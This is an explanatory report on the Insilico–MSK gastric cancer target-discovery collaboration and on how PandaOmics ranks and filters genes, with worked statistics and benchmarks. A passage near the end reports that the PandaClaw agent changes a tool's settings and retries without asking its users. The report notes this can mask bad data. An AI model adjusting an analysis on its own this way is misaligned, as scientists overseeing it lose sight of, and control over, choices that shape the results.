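The stomach tumours in TCGA came from untreated patients, so studying how a cancer changes under a drug requires other samples, such as a pair taken from one patient before and after treatment. Suppose a first biopsy shows extra copies of the HER2 gene and a normal *KRAS* gene. The tumour shrinks on trastuzumab for eight months and then grows again, and a second biopsy shows the same extra copies plus a *KRAS* mutation. The mutation is a good candidate for the cause of the resistance, because it appeared in the same patient after the drug had stopped working. Without the drug's name and the dates, researchers couldn't link the mutation to trastuzumab resistance.

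One pair of biopsies proves little, because the mutation may already have been present in a part of the tumour that the first biopsy missed. The evidence would be much more convincing if ten patients had gained mutations in the same pathway while on trastuzumab, and few patients on other drugs had.

Collecting enough paired tumour samples is difficult. In *Exploring potential molecular resistance and clonal evolution in advanced HER2-positive gastric cancer*, researchers outside MSK sequenced the exomes of tumours from 23 patients before trastuzumab and again after the cancer had progressed. *AURKA*, *MYC*, *STK11* and *LRP6* gained mutations most often, in four patients each. Even if all four genes cause resistance, each would explain at most about a sixth of the cases. With so many genes sequenced in so few patients, some of the four may also have ranked highest by chance.

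MSK may be able to do better. David B. Solit reported that its tumour and blood tests had covered more than 120,000 samples, with 20,227 added in the latest year. The hospital added 11,736 new patients that year, so more than 8,000 of the new samples were additional samples from people it had already tested. Some were repeat tests after a cancer had come back, which are what the project needs. Others were blood tests to go with a tumour test, or tests of a second, unrelated cancer. The figures also cover every type of cancer, and GEC would be a small part of them.

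MSK has also been turning its medical records into data that researchers can search. Its Cancer Data Science Initiative uses language-processing software to extract clinical details from patients' charts, and announced its first release in 2023. The software can process far more charts than staff could, but it makes mistakes. For example, the database might list a patient as having taken trastuzumab when the doctor only wrote that it was an option. For a study of resistance, someone should probably check the important cases by hand.

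### Cleaning and combining the data

A biopsy contains healthy cells as well as cancer cells, and the share of cancer cells is called tumour purity. MSK-IMPACT needs a purity of at least 10 per cent and preferably more than 20, according to *DNA Repair Gene Mutations as Predictors of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Response*. At 20 per cent purity, a mutation in one of the two copies of a gene in every tumour cell will appear in 10 per cent of the DNA copies, well above the 5 per cent that the test can detect. If only half the tumour cells carry the mutation, the figure drops to 5 per cent. At 10 per cent purity it drops further, to 2.5 per cent, and the laboratory will probably miss the mutation. This is a problem for the project because resistance can start in a minority of cells.

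Low purity can also create false signals in RNA and protein data. Some stomach cancers grow as scattered cells within a mass of scar-like tissue. Much of the RNA in such a sample comes from healthy cells, and a gene active in the scar-like tissue may look like a feature of the cancer.

Measurements also differ between laboratories, and these differences are called batch effects. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who took trastuzumab, 50 responded and 50 did not. One gene has a true activity value of 100 in both groups. One laboratory measures it correctly, while another uses a different chemical kit and gets 140. Most of the responders' samples happened to go to the first laboratory.

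| | Responders | Non-responders |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at laboratory A (result: 100) | 40 | 10 |
| Samples at laboratory B (result: 140) | 10 | 40 |
| Average result | 108 | 132 |

The gene now looks 22 per cent more active in tumours that didn't respond, and software searching for causes of resistance would rank it too highly. An analyst who compared patients within each laboratory would see no difference, but only because both laboratories handled some patients of each kind. If laboratory A had handled all the responders and laboratory B all the others, the averages would be 100 and 140, and nobody could tell from these data whether the kit or the cancer caused the difference. Before-and-after pairs are especially prone to this problem because the laboratory may have changed its methods before the second biopsy. The best remedy is to measure some of the old samples again with the new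 method, if any tissue is left.

Changes in the test also leave gaps in the data. *Clinicogenomic predictors of outcomes in patients with hepatocellular carcinoma treated with immunotherapy*, a ten-year MSK study of liver cancer, includes samples tested with four versions of MSK-IMPACT: three with the 341-gene version, 16 with the 410-gene version, 49 with the 468-gene version and 23 with the current 505-gene version. A gene added in the current version has no result for 68 of the 91 samples. If an analyst counted those blanks as normal genes, a mutation that occurs in 20 per cent of tumours would seem to occur in about 5 per cent.

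Missing RNA and protein data are harder to deal with, because patients with these data may differ from those without them. Protein measurements often need more tissue than DNA sequencing. Surgery to remove a stomach tumour provides plenty, but a patient with metastatic disease may have had only a needle biopsy. If the project used only patients with complete data, it could study mostly operable cancers, although the new drugs would be mainly for inoperable ones.

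Some kinds of patient will be scarce or absent. MSK is a specialist hospital in New York, and its patients are probably fitter and better insured than the average American with GEC. Few are likely to have squamous tumours or to live in Asia, where most of the world's stomach cancers occur. The before-and-after pairs will also exclude patients who die within weeks of a drug's failure, before they can have a second biopsy.

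MSK's molecular oncology centre reports that, in its sequencing data, patients of African ancestry had fewer drugs that matched their tumours' alterations than patients of European ancestry. This may be because the research behind those drugs drew mostly on Europeans. Targets found in MSK's data could have the same bias, so Insilico would do well to check its ranking of targets in cohorts from other countries before anyone designs a drug.

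### Consent and de-identification

The patients in MSK's liver cancer study gave written consent under a research protocol approved by the hospital's institutional review board, which reviews research on people to protect their rights and safety. The partners have not named the protocol for the GEC project, so it's unclear what the GEC patients agreed to.

Patients may not have needed to give consent. The Common Rule, the main set of US rules for research on human subjects, doesn't apply to de-identified data, as the New York State Science & Technology Law Center noted in a commentary on an earlier MSK deal. So a hospital can generally remove the identifiers and share the records with a company without asking each patient. MSK supplies de-identified clinical data to its own researchers under guidelines from its Research Data Governance programme, but it has not described the arrangements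 for Insilico.

The simplest way to de-identify a treatment history under US privacy law removes not only names but also every date more exact than the year, which would ruin a study of what changed between two biopsies. Hospitals can avoid this, for example by shifting all of one patient's dates by the same random number of days, which keeps the intervals correct. Unusual patients are harder to protect. Anyone who knew the one EBV-positive patient in Janjigian's study could probably recognise the record from the tumour type and the outcome.

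Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' genetic and other omics data to China, including Hong Kong, and to companies based there. The rule also covers de-identified data. Insilico began in Boston but has offices in mainland China and Hong Kong (Gordon, 2026, *Insilico Medicine, SK Biopharmaceuticals strike $2.5B AI drug discovery deal*). Whether the rule affects the project depends on which part of Insilico handles the data and where, which the partners have not disclosed.

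### The dispute over Paige.AI

MSK has been criticised before for sharing patients' data with an AI company. In February 2018 three MSK insiders launched Paige.AI, which planned to train software to diagnose cancer from images of tissue. The founders were the chairman of pathology, the head of a pathology laboratory and a member of the hospital's executive board. MSK gave the company an exclusive licence to use its archive of 25 million tissue slides and received about 9 per cent of the shares. In September 2018 ProPublica and the New York Times reported that the deal had caused an uproar among the hospital's doctors.

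MSK's pathologists thought it unfair that a few founders would profit from slides and diagnoses that the whole department had built up over 60 years. Experts in charity law asked whether the hospital had let its own people have a valuable asset too cheaply, since it had neither commissioned an independent valuation nor invited other bids. Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman, replied that MSK was "desperate" and had looked for outside investors but found none.

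The pathologists also objected to a company using patients' data for profit without their knowledge. A review board had approved the project, but an MSK vice president said 30 to 40 per cent of patients typically did not consent to sharing. MSK planned to remove those patients' personal information from the images and notes. In a public reply, MSK said the slides stayed at the hospital and Paige.AI received only images and diagnostic data without identifiers. This was a reasonable answer on privacy, but it didn't address the objection of patients who didn't want a company to make money from their data.

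The dispute came during a wider scandal. MSK's chief medical officer, José Baselga, resigned the same month, after reporters found he had not disclosed millions of dollars in payments from companies. In January 2019, ProPublica reported, MSK barred its top executives from the boards of drug and healthcare companies. It also made permanent a ban on board members investing in start-ups that the hospital had helped found. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton then interviewed 36 people and examined 25,000 documents for an outside review. ProPublica reported in April that the firm had found serious failures to follow the hospital's conflict-of-interest policies, but no intentional misconduct and no harm to patients. MSK promised regular audits and said it would publish its researchers' financial interests.

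Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Conflict of Interest and Commitment* (2026), dated four weeks before the Insilico announcement, sets out the current rules. Senior executives still can't join the board of a health company, although a committee of MSK's own board can now make an exception for a compelling reason. Researchers must disclose any shares in companies related to their work. Someone with more than $25,000 of stock in a listed company generally can't lead a treatment trial that the company sponsors or supports. An analysis of existing data is not such a trial, so a scientist with Insilico shares could in principle work on the GEC project, subject to disclosure and any conditions MSK sets.

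The reforms are mostly about who at MSK may profit. ProPublica's reports on them mention no new right for patients to be told when the hospital shares their de-identified data with a company, or to refuse. Alex Zhavoronkov founded Insilico independently of MSK, so there is less reason to worry about insiders than there was with Paige.AI, but the objection that patients may not know their data is being shared applies just as much.

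### What the announcement leaves out

Insilico has not disclosed whether either side is paying the other. Insilico might be paying for the data, MSK might be paying for the analysis, or each might be covering its own costs.

Ownership of a discovery also matters. Nobody can patent a naturally occurring human gene in the United States, but a company can patent a drug that acts on the gene's protein, and sometimes a way of treating patients with that drug. If Insilico had first claim on every target, a surface protein suited to an antibody might go unused, because the company mostly makes pills. If MSK kept the rights, it could license them to an antibody company.

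It is also unknown whether MSK may share the same data with Insilico's competitors. Exclusive access would be worth more to Insilico but harder for MSK to defend after Paige.AI. Publication is also likely to cause friction, because academic researchers want to publish their findings, while a company would prefer to file patents first. Research contracts often settle this by giving the company a month or two to review a paper before it goes to a journal. Without a time limit on that review, outsiders might never learn which targets failed.

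The announcement also omits the number of patients, which would help outsiders judge what the project could find. Suppose MSK supplied data on 200 stomach adenocarcinomas. If the subtypes were as common as in TCGA, about 40 would be genomically stable. If a quarter of those patients had samples from before and after treatment, the partners would have about ten pairs for studying resistance in that subtype.

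### How the drug deals differ

Insilico has been more open about its deals with drug companies. The table shows the largest sums that its partners might pay.

| Partner | Announced | Maximum value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servier | January 2026 | $888 million | New cancer drugs |
| MSK | February 2026 | Not disclosed | New targets for GEC |
| Eli Lilly | March 2026 | $2.75 billion | Oral drugs in preclinical development |
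| SK Biopharmaceuticals | June 2026 | About $2.5 billion, plus royalties | New drugs for neuroimmune conditions |

Most of this money depends on events that may never happen, such as a successful trial. Chowdhry (2026), in *Insilico Medicine And Servier Announce Up To $888 Million*, puts Servier's upfront and near-term payments at no more than $32 million, less than 4 per cent of the total. By Gordon's figures, SK's near-term payments are $18 million, less than 1 per cent of the total.

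These deals also divide the work more clearly. Insilico looks for cancer drugs that meet criteria set in advance, and Servier shares the costs. If a candidate looks promising, Servier is expected to run the later clinical trials, work with regulators and sell the drug. SK will likewise take over late-stage development and sales.

Such a contract is easier to write for a molecule than for a target. The partners can agree in advance how potent and safe a molecule must be, and whoever owns the patent can stop others from selling it. A newly ranked target may not matter to the disease. If it does, competitors can start designing their own drugs against it as soon as they read about it. Any income would come years later, from a drug that hasn't been developed yet.

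The lack of a price therefore doesn't mean that Insilico and MSK expect little from their agreement, and the billions in the other deals don't show what it is worth. Those deals are also weak evidence that PandaOmics finds good targets, because the partners are paying mainly for drugs. Andrew Adams, a group vice president at Lilly, chairs Insilico's Longevity Board, so Lilly's judgment of Insilico is not entirely detached either.

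If the MSK data pointed to a good target, Insilico could design a drug against it and license the drug on terms like Servier's. Neither partner has published the terms that would determine whether MSK received any of the licensing income.

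## How does PandaOmics turn patient data into a ranked list of targets?

PandaOmics first ranks genes by how strongly the evidence connects them to a disease. It then removes genes that lack the properties the user wants, such as encoding a protein that a pill can reach. Insilico Medicine's user manual gives this order on its page *Therapeutic Target and Biomarker ID*. The partners have not published their settings for GEC, but Insilico's scientists have described the calculation in studies of other diseases.

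### Comparing tumours with normal tissue

The calculation starts with two groups of samples, usually diseased tissue and healthy tissue. For each gene, the software compares the amount of RNA in the two groups and expresses the difference as a log fold change:

log fold change = log₂(average in tumours ÷ average in normal tissue)

A gene that averages 400 in tumours and 100 in normal tissue has a log fold change of 2, because 400 is 100 doubled twice. A gene half as active in tumours has a log fold change of −1, and a gene with no difference has 0.

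A large difference can still be due to chance, especially with few samples. *AI-Driven Drug Target Screening Platform Identified Oncogene CACNA2D1 Activated by Enhancer Infestation* (Chung, Leung and colleagues, 2025), a study of nasopharyngeal cancer, used linear regression to test each gene. This gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the gene were equally active in both groups.

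With 20,000 genes, a threshold of 0.05 would let through about 1,000 by chance even if no gene really differed. Statisticians usually deal with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last gene, number i on the list, for which

p(i) ≤ (i ÷ m) × 0.05

where m is the number of genes tested. That gene and all those above it count as significant. If only one gene stood out from 20,000, it would need a p-value of 0.0000025 or less, but the 400th gene on the list needs only 0.001. On average, no more than about 5 per cent of the genes that pass are false alarms, a share known as the false discovery rate. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing AI for the Identification and Validation of Novel Therapeutic Targets*, used this 5 per cent limit for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body.

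The choice of groups to compare matters as much as the statistics. Comparing tumours with normal stomach tissue finds genes that distinguish the two, but most of them will have nothing to do with resistance to trastuzumab. To study resistance, the partners would have to use the before-and-after pairs instead.

The MSK data may also lack normal tissue for comparison. The normal sample in an MSK-IMPACT test is usually white blood cells, which are no substitute for stomach lining in a study of RNA. According to the release notes in Insilico Medicine's *PandaOmics Version 4.0* (2023), since November 2022 users have been able to merge samples from different datasets, correct for batch effects and include datasets that have no normal samples. But the batch correction would be unreliable if every tumour came from MSK and every normal sample came from somewhere else.

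### Combining datasets

Many public datasets are small, so PandaOmics pools their results in a meta-analysis. Chung and colleagues combined p-values with Stouffer's method, which turns each one into a z-score. This is the number of standard deviations between the result and no difference, with a plus sign for a rise and a minus sign for a fall. For k datasets, the combined score is

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) ÷ √k

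If a gene has a z-score of 1.3 in each of four datasets, no single result is significant, since each has a one-sided p-value of about 0.10. The combined score is 5.2 ÷ 2 = 2.6, with a p-value of about 0.005. Combining scores this way can make weak but consistent evidence significant, while a rise in one dataset offsets a fall in another.

In this simple form, each dataset has the same weight. One meta-analysis in *Identification of Therapeutic Targets for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Using PandaOmics* (Pun, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled comparisons that ranged from 3 patients and 7 controls to 80 patients and 8 controls. With equal weights, a fluke in the smallest would count as much as a solid result in the largest. Analysts can avoid this by giving larger datasets more weight.

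They can also leave datasets out. Liu and colleagues started with 12 and dropped one whose results ran opposite to those of 7 of the other 11. That left 437 samples from patients and 216 controls. This is a reasonable way to catch faulty data, but it could be risky in GEC, because a dataset made up mostly of genomically stable tumours might give different results simply because those tumours are different.

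PandaOmics users can switch individual comparisons on and off and see the new ranking immediately. Insilico Medicine suggests using this to compare a ranking based on public data with one that includes the user's own data. For the GEC project, this would be the most direct way to find out what MSK's data add.

### From genes to pathways

Small changes in twenty genes of one growth pathway can matter more than a large change in a single gene. Insilico's method for detecting them is iPANDA, which it published in 2016, four years before it launched PandaOmics. *From Paper to Industrial-scale Platform*, the company's history of the software, describes four steps:

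1. Each gene gets a statistical weight, which is higher if its activity differs reliably between the groups.
2. Genes whose activity rises and falls together form a module, so that one signal shared by ten genes does not count ten times.
3. Each gene gets a topological weight for its position in the pathway. A gene that many of the pathway's routes pass through has a higher weight.
4. The software adds up the contributions of all genes and modules to get the pathway's activation score.

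The contribution of a single gene is

direction × statistical weight × topological weight × log fold change

where the direction is +1 for a gene that promotes the pathway and −1 for one that restrains it. Take a promoting gene with a log fold change of 2 and a restraining gene with a log fold change of −1. If both have a statistical weight of 1 and a topological weight of 0.5, they contribute 1 and 0.5. The pathway's score is 1.5, because losing a brake activates the pathway just as gaining an accelerator does.

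Insilico and its collaborators tested whether iPANDA's pathway scores could predict which patients with breast cancers lacking oestrogen receptors would respond to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel. They measured accuracy by AUC, here the chance that a score puts a random responder and a random non-responder in the right order. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In HER2-positive tumours, 19 pathways exceeded 0.7 in every dataset, as did 8 in HER2-negative tumours. Five other methods found no pathways that exceeded 0.7 in every dataset. This is good evidence that iPANDA gives consistent results across datasets, but an AUC of 0.7 is modest, and predicting who responds to a drug is a different task from finding a target for a new one.

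### The four families of scores

PandaOmics next uses more than 20 models, each of which scores every gene between 0 and 1. Pun, Leung and colleagues (2022) used 21 models in *Hallmarks of aging-based dual-purpose disease and age-associated targets*, while Liu and colleagues used 23. Insilico added two models in January 2022, which probably explains the difference. The models fall into four families.

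| Family | What gives a gene a high score |
|---|---|
| Omics | Changed activity, mutations, or links to pathways and genes involved in the disease |
| Text | Many mentions in papers, patents, grants and clinical trials |
| Funding | Large research grants to study the gene |
| Key opinion leaders | Work on the gene by prominent researchers or in prominent journals |

Thirteen of the 23 models belong to the omics family. Some measure the gene itself, such as how much its activity changes. Others measure its surroundings, so a gene with normal activity can still score well if many of the proteins that interact with its own protein come from genes with changed activity. This is useful because the best target may not be the damaged gene, as with MAT2A in tumours that have lost MTAP.

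The other three families mostly measure how much attention a gene has received. In Insilico Medicine's *Prioritization Scores*, the funding score is the total grant money for research on a gene. The average is about $8.9 million, but the median is $1.7 million, so a small number of genes have received most of the money. One of the opinion-leader scores is the average h-index of the researchers who have published on the gene and the disease. A researcher with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers that have each been cited at least 40 times.

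Attention is some evidence that a target is good, since researchers tend to pursue genes that gave promising results. But they also pursue genes that are easy to study or already fashionable. MET would presumably have scored well on all three families before the RILOMET-1 trial, but patients in that trial who received the drug against it died sooner than those who did not.

### A random walk through genes and diseases

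One of the two models added in 2022 is HeroWalk, short for heterogeneous graph walk. It uses a network of genes and diseases, in which each gene is linked to the diseases it is known to be associated with. The software takes many random walks through the network, following a fixed pattern such as gene, disease, gene.

In an invented network, stomach cancer is linked to genes A and B, and colon cancer is linked to genes B and C. A walk that starts at stomach cancer moves to B with probability ½, then to colon cancer with probability ½, then to C with probability ½, so one walk in eight takes this route. Gene C has no known link to stomach cancer, but it appears near stomach cancer in the walks because the two cancers share gene B.

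In a real network the steps need not be equally likely. According to Insilico Medicine, the number of links a node has controls the probability of moving to it. In general form, the chance of a step from node u to node v is

P(u → v) = f(d_v) ÷ Σ f(d_x)

where d_v is the number of links that v has, and the sum covers every node x of the required type that has a link to u. Insilico has not published the function f. If f falls as the number of links rises, the walks avoid genes with links to almost every cancer, which say little about any particular one.

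The software then turns each node into a vector, a list of numbers, so that nodes that often appear close together in the walks have similar vectors. The usual technique comes from language processing, where it gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar sentences. It adjusts the vectors to make the observed neighbours as probable as possible, using

P(c | u) = exp(x_c · x_u) ÷ Σ exp(x_v · x_u)

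Here P(c | u) is the probability that node c appears near node u, x_c and x_u are their vectors, and the sum runs over all nodes v. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results.

Finally, HeroWalk compares each gene's vector g with the disease's vector d by cosine similarity:

similarity = (g · d) ÷ (|g| × |d|)

where |g| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. Suppose stomach cancer has the vector (3, 4), though real vectors are much longer. A gene with the vector (4, 3) has a similarity of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a gene with (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. The first gene would rank far above the second.

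Another omics score spreads evidence through a network of interacting genes. It starts from known cancer genes and from genes near inherited variants associated with the disease. Insilico calls the method diffusion without giving a formula. A common version is the random walk with restart:

p(t+1) = (1 − r) W p(t) + r p(0)

The vector p(t) holds the probability of being at each gene after t steps, and p(0) puts all the probability on the starting genes. W contains the chances of moving from one gene to another, and r is the chance of jumping back to the start at each step. If three genes S, X and Y are linked in a row, with S as the starting gene and r = ½, the probabilities eventually settle at 0.58 for S, 0.33 for X and 0.08 for Y. Genes close to a known cancer gene therefore score higher than distant ones.

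### Matrix factorisation

The other model from 2022 uses a technique that streaming services use to recommend films. A service has a mostly empty table of viewers and films. It predicts the missing entries from viewers with similar tastes. PandaOmics has a table Y with a row for each gene and a column for each disease. An entry is 1 if the association between the gene and the disease is well known and 0 otherwise.

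The software gives each gene i a short vector u_i and each disease j a short vector v_j. It chooses them so that u_i · v_j comes close to the entry in the table. A standard way to do so is to minimise

Σ (Y_ij − u_i · v_j)² + λ Σ S_ik |u_i − u_k|²

The first sum is the error in reproducing the table. The second adds a penalty when similar genes have different vectors. S_ik is 1 if genes i and k are close neighbours and 0 if not, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Diseases get the same kind of penalty.

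The vectors are too short to store every entry in the table, so they can only capture patterns that many genes and diseases share. Suppose stomach cancer has the vector (0.8, 0.1) and a gene with no known link to it has (0.9, 0.2). The predicted entry is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, although the table contains a 0. Another gene, with the vector (0.1, 0.9), gets 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17, so the first gene is the better candidate.

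The method's weakness is that a 0 can mean either that researchers found no link or that nobody has looked. A gene that nobody has studied has a row of zeros, and only its similarity to other genes can raise its score.

HeroWalk and matrix factorisation also rely mainly on known associations. Based on Insilico's descriptions, new tumour samples would not change either score unless someone added the findings to the network or the table. The same may be true of the mutation score, because Insilico's manual lists public databases, including ClinVar and IntOGen, as its sources and does not mention users' own sequencing. Unless Insilico has adapted the software for the project, MSK's DNA data may be useful mainly for sorting patients into groups, while its RNA and protein data would feed directly into the ranking.

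### Combining the scores

PandaOmics combines the scores into one number per gene. With n scores s₁ to s_n and weights w₁ to w_n, a weighted average is

combined score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_n s_n) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)

In the published studies, all the weights were equal. According to *Prioritization Scores*, the current default uses only five core scores, again with equal weights, and suits well-studied targets. Users can switch on other scores and set each score's weight between 0 and 1.

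Equal weights still give some kinds of evidence more influence than others, because several scores use the same data. The expression score, the pathway score and the scores for a gene's neighbours all depend on which genes became more or less active. A batch effect that made a group of related genes look more active could raise all these scores at once, and this single error would look like agreement between independent methods.

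### Filters

Filters remove genes from the ranked list. The main four have three levels each, which Insilico Medicine's *Druggability Filters* compares to a traffic light.

| Filter | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | Protein family probably not druggable, and no known compound | One of the two conditions met | Druggable family and a known compound |
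| Antibodies | Protein not on a membrane, and no known antibody | Protein secreted or on a membrane, or possibly within reach of an antibody | Protein secreted or on a membrane, and within reach of an antibody |
| Safety | Essential gene with no small molecule in trials | No specific evidence | Non-essential gene, or a small molecule in trials |
| Novelty | More than 168 publications | 50 to 168 publications | Fewer than 50 publications |

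An essential gene is one that an organism or its cells can't live without. The safety filter is a sensible default for a disease like endometriosis, but it could remove good cancer targets. For example, the case for blocking MAT2A was that tumours without MTAP need it more than healthy cells do, but healthy cells may still need it.

Users can also filter targets by tissue, protein family and stage of development. The tissue filter runs from 0, for genes active in all tissues, to 1, for genes active only in the chosen ones. The development filter has four levels. Tclin covers proteins that approved drugs already act on. Tchem covers proteins that a small molecule can bind strongly enough, which for kinases (a large enzyme family that includes TNIK) means working at a concentration below 30 nanomolar. Tbio covers proteins with a known biological role but no such compound, and Tdark covers proteins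 that researchers have barely studied.

The choice between small molecules and antibodies would be especially important in GEC because claudin 18.2 would probably fail a strict small-molecule filter but pass the antibody filter. A search for targets for pills, Insilico's usual kind of drug, might therefore miss it. In the study of ageing, Pun, Leung and colleagues counted 5,626 genes as druggable, just over a quarter of all protein-coding genes. Their filters removed *FOXO*, a well-known ageing gene, and other genes whose proteins switch genes on and off.

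### How a filter changes the list

The following example is invented. It has four genes and four scores with equal weights.

| Gene | Expression | Mutation | Network | Text | Average | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 900 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 210 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 30 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 45 |

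Gene A comes first and gene C third. If the user keeps only genes with fewer than 50 publications, A and B drop out of the list and C moves to the top, although the evidence for C hasn't changed and is still weaker than the evidence for A. If the user switches off the text score instead, the order stays the same but the gap between A and C narrows, with A at 0.77 and C at 0.70.

Pun, Liu and colleagues used both methods in their ALS study. For a "high-confidence" list, they used all the omics and text scores, the grant score and two of the opinion-leader scores, and kept only genes that small molecules already target. For a "novel" list, they used only the omics scores and set the novelty filter higher. They took the top 50 genes from each ranking and, after further checks, chose 17 high-confidence and 11 novel targets.

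They described the second approach as working "without prior knowledge", which is too strong because the omics scores HeroWalk and matrix factorisation both rely on known associations. A gene can also be new as a target for one disease but already known in others. HCK, one of the two novel targets in the endometriosis study, already had an established role in immunity and cancer.

In the ageing study, the settings strongly affected which genes ranked highest. Pun, Leung and colleagues ranked targets for 14 age-related diseases at three levels of novelty. With the high-confidence settings, *CASP3*, *VEGFA* and *MMP9* ranked highly in all 14. *LYN* led the list at medium novelty, and *PPP2CB*, *CDC34*, *FES*, *RHOF* and *RAB24* led it at high novelty. The researchers acknowledged the trade-off that more novel genes have less published evidence behind them.

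It's worrying that the same three genes ranked so highly in diseases as different as Alzheimer's, obesity and osteoarthritis. The team was looking for genes that the diseases share, so it wanted some overlap. But of the 100 leading high-confidence genes, 58 also ranked near the top for a separate group of diseases not associated with age. Pun, Leung and colleagues suggested that well-known genes rank highly because they take part in so many pathways. Another likely reason is that they have been studied so heavily. If a gene ranked highly for GEC, the partners should check whether it ranks just as highly for a dozen unrelated diseases.

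Scientists, not the software, make the final choice of targets, so any success is partly theirs. Liu and colleagues narrowed their rankings to 98 genes and then picked three to test, while Chung's team chose the gene ranked tenth for laboratory work.

### What "generative" means here

In the steps Liu and colleagues describe, PandaOmics compares, scores and sorts genes that are already known. They call it "a generative AI system", and Insilico describes itself as a generative AI company, but generative AI produces new material, such as text, images or designs for molecules. According to the abstract of *PandaOmics* (2024), the main paper on the software, a separate program called Chemistry42 designs new molecules.

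PandaOmics later gained language models. The first, ChatPandaGPT, was added in March 2023 (Insilico Medicine, 2026) and answers questions about papers and the links between genes and diseases. Version 4.0, from November 2023, can also write a report on a chosen gene and disease. These tools could influence which gene a scientist picks, but they didn't change the calculated ranking.

*Prioritization Scores* now describes a fifth family of scores, in which a language model reads papers, patents and trial reports and rates the evidence for a target. The model affects the ranking if a user switches these scores on. They may be better than counting mentions, because a model can distinguish a paper that supports a target from one that rejects it. They still depend on what people have written, so they probably won't help much in assessing a gene that nobody has studied.

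In March 2026, a month after announcing the MSK agreement, Insilico launched PandaClaw, an AI agent that plans and runs an analysis from a written request. One of its tools, TargetClaw, sorts genes into clinical-stage, high-confidence and novel targets and returns up to 25, according to Insilico Medicine's summer update (2026). TargetClaw uses a newer model called TargetPro, which Insilico trained separately for 38 diseases on 22 PandaOmics scores. TargetPro learns from known clinical targets how to combine the scores, instead of giving them equal weights.

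According to Insilico Medicine's manual, PandaClaw can change a tool's settings and try again without asking if the tool fails on unusual data. This saves time, but an unusual value in hospital data may come from a mislabelled sample or a batch effect. The agent keeps its intermediate files, so a scientist can check what it did, and should for a project like this. The partners have not said whether they use PandaClaw or the older ranking.

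### Why a more active gene may not drive the cancer

Most of the calculation so far rests on genes whose activity is higher or lower than normal in diseased tissue. Such a gene may be a poor target for several reasons. Some of the RNA may come from healthy cells in the sample. Cells that divide quickly switch on hundreds of genes for copying DNA and building proteins, regardless of what made them start dividing. A gene may even be more active as part of the cell's defence against the tumour, in which case blocking it would make the disease worse.

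The ageing study's targets included *PTEN* and *EP300*. Both can suppress tumours, and Pun, Leung and colleagues warned that acting on them might raise the risk of cancer. A high score means that a gene is linked to a disease, but it doesn't necessarily show whether a drug should block the gene's protein or boost it.

One of the omics models is called "Causal Inference", and both novel targets in the endometriosis study scored above 0.7 on it. It appears to be the model that Insilico describes as checking whether a gene's neighbours include the proteins that control genes whose activity has changed. This is a reasonable way to look for a cause, but it is still a calculation from RNA levels and a map of known interactions.

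Mutations are better evidence, because if the same gene is mutated in far more tumours than chance would explain, the mutation probably helped those tumours to grow. The main difficulty is telling such mutations from harmless ones, especially in microsatellite-unstable tumours, which have thousands of mutations. Extra gene copies are also ambiguous, because tumours copy long stretches of DNA that can contain several genes at once. A stomach tumour with extra copies of the *HER2* gene usually has extra copies of its neighbour *GRB7* as well.

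Inherited variants have a different advantage in that people have them from conception, so a later cancer can't have caused them. A variant that is more common in patients may therefore point to a gene that affects the risk of the disease. But many variants lie between genes, which can make it hard to tell which gene they affect. A gene that influences whether cancer starts may also be useless as a target once the cancer has spread. Inherited mutations in *CDH1*, for example, cause a form of stomach cancer but don't offer a drug target.

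Gene-knockout screens are more direct. Researchers disable thousands of genes in a large population of cancer cells, one gene per cell, and see which cells stop growing or die. Those cells needed the disabled gene, at least in a dish. A dish has no immune system or blood supply, so a screen can miss genes that matter only in the body.

PandaOmics scores genes using records of how RNA levels change in laboratory cells after researchers disable a gene or make it overactive. A gene's score rises if making it overactive produces changes like those in the disease, and falls if disabling it does, since a drug that blocked the gene might have the same effect. These scores are stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of tissues, because researchers changed the gene directly. They don't show whether tumour cells die without the gene, so the partners would benefit from checking a GEC ranking against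 growth screens in stomach and oesophageal cancer cells.

An antibody-drug conjugate can work against a protein that doesn't drive the tumour, so it matters less whether the target causes the cancer. But RNA data alone can't show whether healthy cells also have the protein. In Chung's study, *ROBO1* ranked 38th and its RNA was consistently higher in tumours, but when the team measured the protein, they found raised levels in normal cells too.

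## How well does the software pick targets in benchmarks?

In Insilico's own benchmark, about 72 per cent of the genes at the top of its newest model's lists were known clinical targets, meaning a drug against them had already reached trials for the disease. Language models and a public database did much worse. This is good evidence that the software can identify the kind of gene drug companies pursue, but weaker evidence that it can find good targets nobody has tried, which is what Insilico and MSK are looking for.

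### The Time Machine test

Testing a ranking against known targets can be misleading, because the software may have used the same knowledge to make the ranking. Insilico addresses this with a test it calls the Time Machine. If the cut-off is the end of 2015, for example, the software ranks genes for a disease using only data from before that date. Analysts then count how many of the genes that became targets in clinical trials from 2016 onwards are near the top.

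Pun and colleagues used two measures for this in their ALS study. Enrichment compares the top of the list with all the genes that a score covers:

enrichment = log₂[(targets in top k ÷ k) ÷ (all targets ÷ N)]

where N is the number of genes covered. Say that 40 of 20,000 genes later become targets for a disease, and 4 of them are in the top 100. A random hundred would contain 0.2 on average. The list has 20 times as many, so its enrichment is log₂ 20, or 4.3. If the top k contains no targets, the researchers enter 0.1 instead, because zero has no logarithm.

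The other measure is significance:

significance = −log₁₀ P

where P is the probability that k random genes would include more targets than the top k did. A random hundred would include more than four of the 40 targets about once in 600,000 draws, which gives a significance of 5.8. A list with one target in its top 10 would have a higher enrichment, 5.6, but a lower significance, because a single hit is more likely to be luck.

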